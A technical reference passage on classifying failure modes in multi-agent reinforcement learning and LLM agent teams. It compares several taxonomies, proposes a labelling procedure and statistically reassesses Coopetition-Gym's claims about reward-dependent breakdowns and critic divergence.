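*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) covers five failure modes for agents with different goals: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Manheim classifies them by mechanism, based on how agents' models of the system and of each other go wrong.

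Accidental steering, for example, happens when several agents together push a system past a point that none of them would have reached alone. Suppose raising a shared quantity helps until it reaches 10 and does harm beyond that. Three agents that each raise it by 4 would be harmless individually, but together they bring it to 12.

Manheim counts an agent's behaviour as a failure only if it harms the agent's own outcome because of what other agents do. Two sellers that learn to overcharge their customers don't qualify, since both gain. He calls his list of failure modes "conceptually complete", but notes that his examples mostly involve two parties and that he leaves out failures unrelated to over-optimizing a measure. The list is hard to apply to trained networks, because an agent's model of its partner is usually implicit in its weights and doesn't appear in the record of a run.

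Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' incentives. Agents fail to cooperate in both miscoordination, where they have the same objective, and conflict, where their objectives differ. In collusion, agents cooperate when others would prefer that they didn't, so this category takes account of the outsiders that Manheim's definition excludes.

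Incentives are an awkward basis for comparing reward configurations, however, because the reward sets the incentives. Suppose two agents learn to contribute nothing under both private and cooperative reward. If the researcher takes their objectives from the rewards, the same behaviour is classed as conflict under private reward and miscoordination under cooperative reward. Taking the objectives from the payoffs avoids the inconsistency.

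Pant and Yu name three categories for Coopetition-Gym: trust collapse amplification, value-destroying convergence and convergence-mode shift. Only value-destroying convergence can describe a single run. "Amplification" and "shift" describe a difference between two reward configurations, so a researcher looking at one run has no way of deciding whether it belongs in either category. (Whether the experiments support the three categories is a separate matter.)

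| Classification | Level | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Matignon and colleagues | Causes and mechanisms | Exploitation, harm to outsiders, numerical divergence |
| Manheim | Mechanisms | Failures from which all the agents gain |
| Hammond and colleagues | Incentives, a kind of cause | Differences in behaviour within each category |
| Pant and Yu | Symptoms, and changes between configurations | A rule for assigning individual runs |

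### A decision order

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis. Nobody has validated it, and the thresholds are suggestions. It assigns labels based on symptoms, and it measures payoffs rather than rewards, so identical behaviour gets the same label under every reward configuration.

1. Check that all recorded returns, payoffs and value estimates are finite. If any is not, the label is numerical divergence.
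2. Check whether behaviour has settled. Divide the last fifth of training into ten equal windows and average each agent's action in each window. If an agent's highest and lowest averages differ by more than a tenth of its range of actions, the run is unsettled. This counts as a breakdown if the average payoffs also fail the minimum in step 3, or if the task requires stable behaviour.
3. Compare the total payoff with a minimum derived from a reference policy, and each agent's payoff with the amount it could guarantee itself. If a settled run fails either comparison, the tests below determine the label.
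4. Compare the payoffs of outsiders, such as customers, with what they get under the reference policy. If they lose more than a margin chosen in advance, the label is harm to outsiders.
5. Pair each agent with partners from other runs. If the new pairs fail the minimum that the original pair met, the label is failure with new partners.

Step 3 needs tests that distinguish kinds of poor outcome:

| Failure mode | Test |
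|---|---|
| Exploitation | One agent earns less than it could guarantee itself, while a partner earns more than its own guarantee |
| Incompatible choices | Each agent's action belongs to a good equilibrium, but not to the same one, and one agent could raise everyone's payoff by switching alone |
| Mutual defection | No agent can gain by switching alone. A joint switch would benefit everyone, but some agent could then gain by switching back |
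| Poor equilibrium | No agent can gain by switching alone. A joint switch would benefit everyone, and no agent could gain by switching back |

The friends who go to different cafés have made incompatible choices, since either could improve the evening for both by switching cafés. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents who both defect would do better if both cooperated, but each could then gain by defecting. The climbing-game agents stuck at b are at a poor equilibrium because both would do better at a, and neither would gain by leaving it once both were there.

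Mutual defection and a poor equilibrium produce similar scores but need different fixes. Changing the incentives can help when agents defect, but not when their rewards already favor the better outcome and they can't reach it.

Some failing runs won't fit any row, such as those in which climbing-game agents explore too much and stay at c. These runs should go into an "unclassified" group, because forcing them into the nearest row would make the table look more complete than it is. If the group grows large, the table needs another failure mode.

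The switching tests are easy to compute when the payoffs are explicit formulas. In environments with memory, the researcher has to decide whether partners may respond to the switch. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent gains by defecting once if the partner's later actions stay fixed, but may lose if the partner can retaliate. Fixing the partners' recorded actions keeps the test the same for every algorithm, but ignores retaliation that may be sustaining cooperation.

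Averaging over windows can also hide short cycles. In a run of a million steps, each window in step 2 covers 20,000 steps, so a cycle shorter than that would average out and the run would look settled. Repeating the check with shorter windows would reveal the cycle.

Step 4 requires an environment that records what happens to outsiders. Step 5 requires saved policies, and it takes a lot of compute as groups grow. With two agents and seven seeds, there are 42 ways to pair the first agent from one run with the second agent from a different run.

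The order of the checks matters because a failure at one step can make later checks meaningless. A diverged run has no final payoff to compare with a minimum, and the final payoff of an unsettled run depends on when training stopped. The first failed step gives the primary label, but researchers should record any other failures as secondary labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of language-model agents that can consult stronger models, likewise gives each failed run a primary label and reports any additional labels separately.

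Relabelling the runs, once with each threshold halved and once with each doubled, is also a useful check. If many labels change, a difference between reward configurations could be an artefact of the thresholds.

### The finite fraction

For step 1, a researcher can compute the fraction of a run's logged returns that are finite, the measure from Pant and Yu described earlier. This fraction was below 1 in 68 of 8,683 runs. Most of those 68 runs came from the three deterministic-policy algorithms in the Apache environment and from MASAC in an environment where a supplier depends on a single buyer. Reporting only that 99.2 percent of runs stayed finite would hide this concentration.

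The 68 runs can't be all the diverged ones, because Pant and Yu's counts of diverged runs in the Apache environment alone add up to 82. Some diverged runs must be missing from the 8,683 or counted there as finite, so 0.8 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often training diverged.

The finite fraction does not detect failures in which every value stays finite, or a divergence that is about to happen. A run whose value estimates are growing rapidly when training ends has a fraction of 1, even if they would have overflowed a few thousand steps later. A longer run with the same seed might get a different label.

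Averaging the fraction over runs also loses information. If one run in ten diverges at the start and the others stay finite, the average is about 0.9. If all ten diverge in the last tenth of training, the average is also about 0.9, although none of them produces a usable policy. The number of runs with a fraction below 1 distinguishes the two cases.

### Four invented runs

We can try out the procedure on the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The minimum is a total reward of 4 per round, with at least 1 for each agent. Every run lasts a million steps.

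| Run | Record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finite and settled. Each agent defects in 97 percent of rounds, and they earn about 1.09 each | Mutual defection |
| B | Finite. Long periods of cooperation alternate with periods of defection, and the agents average 2.8 and 2.5 | No breakdown, unless the task requires stable behaviour |
| C | From step 300,000, one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. From step 800,000, all returns are NaN | Numerical divergence, with exploitation as a secondary label |
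| D | Finite and settled. Both agents cooperate and earn 3 each, but they average 1.2 with partners from other runs | Failure with new partners |

Run B never converges, but it passes because its total of 5.3 is above 4 and neither agent falls below 1.

Run C fits two labels, divergence and exploitation. Its finite fraction is 0.8, and before it diverged, its total of 5 per round met the minimum, but the exploited agent fell below its own minimum. The procedure puts divergence first because the run ended without a usable policy. Someone studying incentives could reasonably put exploitation first, which began half a million steps earlier.

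Recording when each failure began lets readers apply either rule. It also helps to avoid a hasty explanation. In run C, exploitation came first, but it didn't necessarily cause the divergence, and no one knows whether the exploited agent would have started defecting if training had continued normally.

The label for run D doesn't identify the mechanism. Perhaps each pair learned to cooperate only after its own opening sequence of moves, which new partners don't know. Checking this would require comparing the agents' responses to familiar and new partners.

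### Testing whether labellers agree

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have done more to test their categories. Each team produces a log of its messages and actions, called a trace, which people can read and label.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 runs as breakdowns and agree on 90 of the runs. Chance agreement would be 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.44. Correcting for chance matters a lot for rare failure modes, since labellers can agree on most runs by answering "no breakdown".

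Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy called MAST from 150 traces with the help of six human experts. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result. The experts labelled five traces in each of three rounds and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Their kappa was 0.79 on systems that hadn't been used to develop the categories. A language model that labelled traces had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts.

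The 0.79 is the more informative human agreement score, because agreement on the traces that shaped the definitions is likely to be inflated. Cemri and colleagues also caution that the same surface behaviour can have different root causes, so labellers who agree on a mode may still disagree about what to fix.

Later studies show some limits of a fixed list. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a consensus process left a group's forecast anchored at the midpoint, a failure that didn't fit cleanly into any single MAST mode. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failure modes that occur among agents serving different principals and have no MAST counterpart. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5 percent exact agreement on primary MAST labels, but warns that several modes can't occur unless the agents communicate.

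The warning about communication applies to reinforcement learning too. In a game with only one good equilibrium, agents can't fail by choosing different good equilibria, so a count of zero such failures is no evidence that the algorithm can avoid them. Comparisons of failure rates need to account for which failures are possible in each environment.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sort failed traces into nine root-cause categories. They mark and label every failure in a trace, then find the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. That failure's single label becomes the category for the whole trace. They use yes/no questions to settle close cases. For example, an agent that departs from a correct plan gets a different label from one that misunderstands the goal and makes the wrong plan. Under this rule, run C would probably get the label exploitation.

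Three people labelled 30 traces independently, and agreement between pairs averaged a kappa of 0.89. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the traces came from the same three settings that the researchers had used to develop the categories. A single label per trace also leaves out many failures, since one set of 44 traces contained 295. Barke and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the full list of failures.

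Reading and labelling all 170 traces took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each. At 20 minutes per run, Coopetition-Gym's 6,720 baseline runs would take 2,240 hours to label, which is a good reason to use rules that a computer can apply.

Language models are a cheaper alternative, but they may not agree. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges given the same inputs and failure definitions could still attribute a failure differently. The judges received only the final answer and the correct one, so they could not identify failures to finish that were clear during execution. Similarly, a labeller who sees only final payoffs cannot distinguish mutual defection from a poor equilibrium.

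Agreement does not show that the categories are right, since two people can consistently apply the same bad rule. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, deny that there is a hidden true taxonomy. Their system, AdaMAST, writes a new list of failure modes for each agent system from that system's traces. It accepts a list only if four language-model labellers reach an average kappa of 0.75, which the researchers say tests only whether the labels can be used consistently.

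The AdaMAST paper compares its lists of failure modes for six domains as evidence against a universal list. The average overlap between two lists was 0.14, calculated by dividing the number of modes they share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of eight modes with two in common would have about this overlap. The overlap is low partly because AdaMAST is designed to find failures specific to each system's roles and subject matter, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller set of general modes.

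Some lists of failure modes are better than others, even though there is no true taxonomy. In a comparison with expert labels on a separate dataset, AdaMAST's list reached a kappa of 0.68, against 0.52 for the dataset's own hand-written categories. In reinforcement learning, some distinctions also have exact definitions, such as whether a value is NaN or whether an agent could gain by switching alone, and these don't depend on anyone's reading of a trace. Which distinctions to turn into separate modes still depends on the list's purpose.

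No one appears to have tested the labels in any of the reinforcement-learning classifications above for agreement. Where a program applies the rules, two teams could each write their own labelling program from the same written definitions and apply it to the same saved runs. The runs should come from environments that were not used to develop the definitions. Low agreement would mean that phrases such as "settled" or "good equilibrium" leave too much to interpretation.

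## Checking whether the reward changed the breakdown

Pant and Yu claim that the same algorithm in the same environment fails through different mechanisms depending on the reward. They list three failure modes as evidence and later refer to four. The fourth is presumably numerical divergence, which they describe separately.

| Failure mode | Algorithm and environment | Private reward | Integrated reward |
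|---|---|---|---|
| Trust collapse | MADDPG, PartnerHoldUp (a supplier tied to one buyer) | About 2 of 7 runs | About 1 of 7 runs |
| Value-destroying convergence | MASAC, CooperativeNegotiation | Negative returns in 3 of 7 runs | Returns around 24,000, no count of failures |
| Convergence-mode shift | MASAC, CoalitionFormation | Returns settle at a fixed value, no count | Returns spike, no count |
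| Numerical divergence | MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, Apache | 4 of 39 runs | 39 of 39 runs |

The convergence-mode shift is the only row in which one algorithm fails in two different ways in the same environment. In the other rows, a single kind of failure becomes more or less common. A change in frequency would still be breakdown variation, but it supports a weaker claim than Pant and Yu's.

### Trust collapse

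MADDPG's trust collapsed in about one run in seven under integrated reward and about two in seven under private reward. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the reward made no difference.

Suppose the reward makes no difference, so the three runs that collapsed would have collapsed anyway. The labels "private" and "integrated" are then assigned at random with respect to collapse, seven of each, and all 364 ways of choosing three collapsed runs from the 14 are equally likely. All three are private runs in 35 of these, two are in 147, one is in 147, and none is in 35. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of every split that is no more likely than the observed one. The observed split is one of the two most likely, so the sum includes every split and p = 1, which gives no evidence that the reward affected how often runs collapsed.

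Seven runs are also too few to estimate each failure rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.4 to 58 percent for one failure in seven runs, and 4 to 71 percent for two.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of statistical errors when researchers compare two algorithms' performance. The same reasoning applies to failure counts. If the true rates are $p_1 = 1/7$ and $p_2 = 2/7$, with mean $\bar p$, the usual approximation for the number of seeds per configuration is

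$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 130 seeds, or about 140 with Fisher's test, which is slightly stricter.

Pant and Yu also don't make clear what they counted. They give no threshold for trust collapse, and they put an approximation sign in front of both counts, which is odd for a tally of seven runs. They also write in their appendix that the environments in this group have no relational state that changes with the agents' actions, which would mean that trust cannot collapse in them.

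The project's documentation contradicts the appendix. According to Coopetition-Gym's *partner holdup* page, trust does change in this environment, and an episode ends if the weak partner's trust in the strong one falls below 0.10. The documentation seems to define "trust collapse" numerically only on its *trust dilemma* page, as average trust below 0.05, but that page describes a different environment.

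A few defections can bring trust down to 0.10. According to the documentation, changes in the weak partner's trust are multiplied by 1 + 0.70 × 0.85, or about 1.6. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and a strong defection removes 1.6 times the platform's usual 30 percent of current trust, or about 48 percent. Three defections in a row then take trust to 0.26, 0.14 and 0.07. A few unlucky exploratory actions could therefore end an episode, so a definition of a collapsed run also has to state how many of its episodes must end early.

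The reported counts provide no evidence that integrated reward makes collapse less common, though the claim is plausible. The strong partner's interdependence weight is 0.35, so integrated reward gives it some incentive to spare the weak partner that it lacks under private reward.

### Value-destroying convergence

Pant and Yu don't say how many of MASAC's integrated runs failed in the negotiation environment. The best case for their claim is that none did, but even then, Fisher's test gives p = 0.19 for the three failures in seven under private reward. Four failures against none would give p = 0.07, and five would give p = 0.02. With seven seeds, a researcher can therefore distinguish a configuration from a failure-free one at the 5% level only if at least five of its runs fail.

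A count of zero doesn't mean a rate of zero either. The largest failure rate $r$ that would still produce seven clean runs 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-r)^7 = 0.05$$

which gives $r \approx 0.35$. MASAC could fail in 35 percent of integrated runs and still plausibly show no failures in seven. That is not far below the 43 percent observed under private reward. To bring the bound down to 5 percent, a researcher would need 59 runs without a failure.

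If the difference is as large as it looks, running more seeds would quickly strengthen the evidence. Six failures in 14 runs against none in 14 would give p = 0.016.

These three runs are at least clearly breakdowns, and the documentation suggests how they could happen. According to Coopetition-Gym's *cooperative negotiation*, each agent picks one number per step. Before an agreement, the number is a proposal, and when the two proposals are within 10 of each other, their average becomes the agreed contribution. After that, the number is the agent's actual contribution. An agent that misses the agreed level by more than 10 receives a penalty of three times the difference.

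The worst of the three returns, −14,736, is about −74 per agent per step for two agents over 100 steps. If each agent has an endowment of 100, two agents that agree to contribute 58 and then contribute nothing would each get 100 − 3 × 58 = −74 per step. The best return, −6,223, would correspond to an agreed contribution of about 44.

It would be strange for a self-interested agent to learn this, because it could raise its payoff from −74 to about 124 by unilaterally honouring the agreement. The pair is therefore not at an equilibrium, and neither agent is exploiting the other, so the decision order in the previous section would leave these runs unclassified.

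The agents must also behave differently before and after the agreement. An agent that always picked the same number could never breach, because the agreed level would be within 5 of that number. MASAC's randomized policies could breach by accident, but the penalties probably wouldn't be large enough to make the return negative. With an agreement at 50 and contributions drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the average penalty is 72 and the average payoff before the penalty is at least 123, so the average return is still positive.

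At least some runs behaved differently under integrated reward, because a difference in units can't explain the whole gap in return. Even if each agent's reward included its partner's full payoff of 100 and left out the partner's penalty, the same behaviour would give a return of about 5,200, far below 24,000. It is uncertain whether the reward or the random seeds caused the difference in behaviour.

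### Convergence-mode shift

For MASAC in the coalition environment, Pant and Yu report that returns spike under integrated reward and settle at a fixed value under private reward. They don't say how many runs showed each pattern, so Fisher's test can't be applied.

The only example of a fixed value is "114,833 × 6", which is ambiguous because the environment has six agents. If each agent earned 114,833, the total would be about 689,000. But the reference policy that is best for the group gets only 421,152 there, even under integrated reward, which adds partners' payoffs. The value is more likely the whole group's return, repeated in six records or runs.

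It may not be a bad return. In the platform's team-production formula, six agents with total contribution $S$ earn a combined payoff of $25S^{0.7} - S$ per step, and each can contribute at most 50. With these default constants, an episode of 150 steps gives:

| Behaviour | Total contribution per step | Total payoff per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent free-rides, and none can gain by changing alone | 35 | 40,000 |
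| The reported fixed value | 179 | 114,833 |
| Every agent contributes the maximum | 300 | 158,000 |

On these figures, the agents each contribute about 60 percent of the maximum and earn nearly three times the free-riding payoff. This run would count as a breakdown only if the minimum were set high. The calculation leaves out the environment's rule for excluding agents that contribute too little, and the environment may override some of the constants, as Apache evidently does. Still, when training succeeds, the return usually stops changing.

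Contributions are capped, which also limits the agents' real returns, so a spike in returns below that limit could be an improvement rather than a failure. When Pant and Yu call a spike a failure, they probably mean one that precedes numerical divergence, since they also report that 14 of 140 MASAC runs in the collective-action group produced NaNs, all of them under integrated reward.

If so, it matters where those 14 runs occurred, and the accounts conflict. MASAC converged in the Apache environment under all three rewards. Pant and Yu list 22 diverged runs outside Apache, 21 from M3DDPG and one from MADDPG. Unless that list was meant to cover only deterministic-policy algorithms, the 14 MASAC runs occurred neither in Apache nor outside it, which is impossible. The summary of finite fractions, however, places MASAC's failures mainly in PartnerHoldUp, which is not in the collective-action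 group.

This is the only listed failure mode that could show one algorithm breaking in two different ways in the same environment. However, the report gives no counts and leaves the location of one of the two behaviors unclear, and the second behavior may not be a failure.

### Numerical divergence

The evidence from Apache is much better. Pant and Yu trained MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG there, with 13 seeds per algorithm under each reward. All 39 runs diverged under integrated reward and all 39 under cooperative reward, but only four of 39 did under private reward.

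The table reports a separate test for each of the three algorithms. They are closely related and may share a weakness, so pooling them would exaggerate the amount of evidence. The last column uses only the six seeds added after the baseline, which someone who noticed the pattern in the first seven seeds could treat as a fresh test of it.

| Algorithm | Diverged under integrated reward | Diverged under private reward | p, all 13 seeds | p, six later seeds |
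|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 13 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |
| MATD3 | 13 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 0.000003 | 0.015 |
| M3DDPG | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

For MADDPG, a split this extreme would occur by chance about twice in 10 million random assignments. There are 10,400,600 ways to assign 13 of the 26 runs to one reward, and only two of them completely separate the diverged runs from the others.

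Fisher's test treats the 26 runs as unrelated, although each seed appears under both rewards. A stricter test, which compares the two runs that share a seed, supports the same conclusion. In all 13 pairs, only the integrated run diverged. If the reward made no difference, either run in such a pair would be equally likely to be the one that diverged, and the chance of all 13 divergences occurring under the same reward would be 1 in 4,096.

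MADDPG's true divergence rate under private reward could still be as high as 21 percent, by the same calculation as before with 13 runs. But under integrated reward it is almost certainly above 79 percent, so the gap is large even in the worst case.

All four private-reward divergences occurred with seeds 106 to 108. M3DDPG diverged with all three of these seeds and with none of the other ten. If its three failures were spread at random over the 13 seeds, they would fall on exactly these three about once in 286 times.

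M3DDPG also diverged in 21 runs in five other environments, always with the same seeds, 106 to 108. Three seeds and three rewards in five environments make at most 45 runs, so nearly half of them diverged. None of the 105 baseline runs in those environments diverged, if the published list is complete for M3DDPG.

Seed numbers are arbitrary, so this pattern suggests that something else changed between the baseline and the later runs, perhaps the code, a default setting or the length of training. For example, MATD3 with seed 106 diverged in a run of a million steps, but Pant and Yu's account implies that it also completed a run of 600,000 steps without diverging.

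A change between batches could easily look like an effect of the reward if a researcher compared old runs under one reward with new runs under another. In Apache, the rewards can still be compared because each batch includes all of them. In the baseline alone, each of the three algorithms diverged in all seven integrated runs and none of the private runs, which gives p = 0.0006. With seeds 106 to 108, however, M3DDPG diverged under all three rewards, so whatever changed between batches was enough to remove the effect for that algorithm.

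Private reward doesn't always protect the other two algorithms either. In Pant and Yu's separate experiment with shorter runs, all 45 private-reward runs diverged, 15 for each algorithm. This result is important for explaining the divergence, but the difference in the main runs still holds.

It is unclear whether Apache has five or six agents. This affects any calculation of how large the integrated rewards were, but not the counts, provided that all the runs had the same number of agents. The seeds all come from one environment, which has unusually high returns. Pant and Yu don't break down most of the diverged runs outside Apache by reward, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds in other environments.

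### Two clusters of outcomes

Some failures have no obvious cut-off, but the returns fall into a high group and a low group, as MATD3's do in PlatformEcosystem, the platform-and-developers environment. Pant and Yu applied Hartigan's dip test there.

The dip test uses a plot of the fraction of runs with returns at or below each value, which forms a staircase from 0 to 1. If the returns form one cluster, the staircase gets steeper up to the cluster's peak and flatter after it. If they form two, it has two steep stretches with a flat one between them. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the closest cumulative curve of a distribution with only one peak. With 16 runs, it can range from about 0.03 to 0.25. The p-value is usually the share of samples from a uniform distribution that would have a dip at least as large.

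| Algorithm | Runs | Dip | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 16 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
| MADDPG | 16 | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG | 16 | 0.088 | 0.349 |

Pant and Yu conclude from the last row that M3DDPG has a single, widely spread cluster, but a p-value of 0.349 isn't evidence of that. Sixteen runs may be too few to detect two clusters. LOLA's returns dropped by a similar amount, but Pant and Yu report no dip test for it.

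A dip test on runs pooled across rewards doesn't show why there are two clusters or whether the reward moves runs from one to the other. To test for such a shift, a researcher would count the runs in each cluster under each reward and apply Fisher's exact test.

The clusters may also reflect the two batches of runs. If no return is negative, adding three runs to seven can't lower an average by more than 30 percent, yet the averages fell by at least 59 percent when Pant and Yu added seeds. The new runs must therefore have been much worse than the old ones. Pant and Yu also tested only 16 runs, which is suspicious because ten seeds under three rewards would give 30. Seven baseline runs under one reward and three later seeds under all three would give 16, but Pant and Yu don't say that this was the mix.

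The payoff formula may explain what happened in the low cluster. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* gives the platform company a maximum contribution of 150 and each developer one of 80. Under the basic payoff formula described earlier, the company earns at least 100 per step and each developer at least 80, whatever they do. With four developers, the total is at least 420 per step, or 42,000 in a full 100-step episode.

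The high cluster begins at around 42,000. Returns in the low cluster, between about 2,500 and 3,400, are possible only if the episodes ended within about eight steps. The same documentation page says that episodes in this environment can end early through "ecosystem death". Pant and Yu also give a count of two agents for this environment. With two agents, the limit would be 18 steps, so early endings would still explain the low returns.

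If that is right, the researcher can detect this failure mode by counting the runs whose episodes end early, instead of inferring it from the shape of a distribution. The count is exact and works with any number of seeds.

### Striking cases among hundreds of pairs

All these p-values assume that the researcher chose the comparison before seeing the results. Pant and Yu had 311 algorithm-environment pairs to choose from (16 algorithms in 20 environments, minus nine exclusions), and they don't say how they chose the ones they discuss.

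Suppose every algorithm failed in 20 percent of runs in every environment, whatever its reward. With seven seeds per reward, a given algorithm-environment pair would have a 6.2 percent chance of no failures under one reward and at least three under the other. About 19 of the 311 pairs would then look at least as striking as MASAC in the negotiation environment. If the failure rate were 5 percent, one or two would.

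Differences in average performance can mislead in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with only the seed changed between runs. When the runs were split into two groups of five, a test found a difference between the groups' learning curves (p = 0.0016), although the settings were identical. The paper also warns against reporting only the best of several runs.

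A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of comparisons someone could have picked. With three rewards, each of the 311 pairs allows three comparisons, for 933 in total. MADDPG's p-value in Apache becomes 0.0002 and MATD3's becomes 0.0025. M3DDPG's rises to 0.10, so it is no longer significant. The results for trust collapse and value-destroying convergence weren't significant even before the correction. The dip tests also need correcting, because Pant and Yu run them when returns already appear to form two clusters. If all 311 pairs had a single cluster, up to one or two would be expected to reach p = 0.005 by chance.

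Pant and Yu's sensible rule is to run a quick test before making a claim and to claim only what the test supports. They followed it in the extended Samsung-Sony environment, dropping a two-cluster theory after a dip test on 30 runs gave p = 0.88. They report no such test for trust collapse, value-destroying convergence or the convergence-mode shift.

Of the four claims, the evidence supports only the one about numerical divergence, and it is stronger for MADDPG and MATD3 than for M3DDPG. Value-destroying convergence is a real failure that needs testing with more seeds. Trust collapse can't be counted until it is defined. The claim that the convergence mode shifted needs counts, as well as a reason to call the private-reward runs failures. Pant and Yu have shown that changing the reward can greatly change how often one failure mode occurs in one environment, but not that it makes an algorithm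 fail in a different way.

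## Finding the cause of a reward-dependent breakdown

The Apache runs are a good place to look for a cause, because MADDPG works there under private reward but breaks under integrated reward. However, switching from private to integrated reward simultaneously adds partners' payoffs to the signal, makes the signal larger, and changes its spread.

To separate the possible causes, a researcher takes a run that fails and changes one factor at a time until the failure stops, then makes the reverse change to a run that works. If the reverse change produces the failure, that factor is a cause. A factor that neither stops nor produces the failure may still matter, because another factor may already be enough to break the run.

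### How a critic's error feeds on itself

A critic learns partly from its own estimates. Suppose it has a single adjustable weight $w$ and estimates the value of state A as $w$ and of state B as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The agent moves from A to B, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards its target gives

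$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08w$$

A and B share the weight, so raising the estimate for A also raises the one for B, and the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. The error grows by 8 percent per update. 32-bit floating-point numbers go up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and a weight that starts at 1 passes this limit after about 1,150 updates. The computer then records infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN.

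A single NaN in the critic ruins the run. The actor updates its policy using the critic, so the actor's weights become NaN, and then its actions become NaN too. In a team environment, every agent's payoff depends on the total contribution, so all the payoffs also become NaN. Further training can't repair this, because adding a correction to NaN still gives NaN.

Updates on state B shrink $w$. If the episode ends there, the target is zero, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.6. The weight therefore grows in the long run only if more than about 87 percent of the updates use state A. Whether a critic diverges can thus depend on which steps are in the replay buffer.

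Deterministic actors make the problem worse. They move towards the action with the critic's highest value estimate, which is often too high, and the inflated estimate then enters the next target. A randomized policy spreads its choices across actions, so a single overestimated action has less effect on the target.

### What larger rewards change

In the one-weight example, multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the estimates by ten but leave the growth rate at 8 percent, so overflow would come only about 30 updates sooner. Reward size matters more in a network with several layers.

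The simplest stand-in for two layers is a critic whose estimate is the product of two weights, $uv$. Let it learn a fixed target $y$ by gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate $\alpha$. Close to the solution, each step overshoots by more than the last if $\alpha(u^2 + v^2) > 2$. Since $uv = y$, the sum $u^2 + v^2$ is at least $2y$, so training can't settle if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{y}$$

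This critic can learn targets up to 1,000 at a learning rate of 0.001, and up to 100,000 at 0.00001. Tripling the reward therefore requires cutting the learning rate to a third. Some optimizers, such as Adam, weaken this effect by dividing each gradient by its recent size.

The number format can also set a much lower limit. According to Pant and Yu, the programs for MADDPG, MATD3, M3DDPG and MASAC do part of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers when the hardware supports it, which saves time. The largest finite 16-bit number is 65,504. A reward of 1,000 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100,000 in the long run at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a critic couldn't represent the correct value in this format.

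### The 135-run experiment

Pant and Yu considered three explanations for the Apache divergence. Partners' payoffs might create interactions between the agents' gradients that the critics can't handle. The larger rewards might overflow. Or the critics' default learning rate of 0.001 might be too high, since ISAC uses 0.0003.

The experiment covered MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG under all three reward configurations, with critic learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and five seeds (99 to 103). This made 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135 runs of 100,000 steps each, which cost about $250 in total.

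All 135 runs recorded NaN at step 120, including the 45 under private reward. Pant and Yu conclude that neither partners' payoffs nor reward size is the immediate cause, because private reward doesn't include partners' payoffs and so isn't enlarged by them. They also rule out the learning rate, which leaves the way this family of algorithms updates its critics. In their account, the first update overflows because of the scale of Apache's rewards.

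Pant and Yu then have to explain why most private-reward runs survived in the main experiments. In those experiments, the agents collected more data before the first update, and Pant and Yu place the critical point at step 300. They think the extra data let some private-reward runs escape, while partners' payoffs kept the integrated and cooperative runs from doing so.

### Problems with this reading

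The objections below are this reference's own reasoning, apart from the last, which comes from Pant and Yu's report itself.

The short experiment didn't reproduce the effect it was meant to explain. All 15 private-reward runs with these algorithms and seeds stayed finite in the main experiments, but the same 15 combinations diverged in the short experiment at the default learning rate. When every run fails, the experiment can show that failure doesn't require partners' payoffs, but it can't show that those payoffs make no difference in settings where some runs survive.

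The experiment also did not vary the timing of the first update, even though the explanation depends entirely on it. The timing differed only between the short experiment and the main runs, which also differed in length and perhaps in other settings.

Reward size could also be the cause, because private rewards in Apache are already large. The surviving private-reward runs ended with average returns between 210,000 and 643,000, or about 580 to 1,790 per agent per step over 60 steps and six agents. In the other four collective-action environments, ISAC earns between 226 and 472 per agent per step, even under integrated reward. If rewards of several hundred are enough to break these critics, private reward will break them too. Dividing Apache's rewards by 1,000 could test the effect of size alone.

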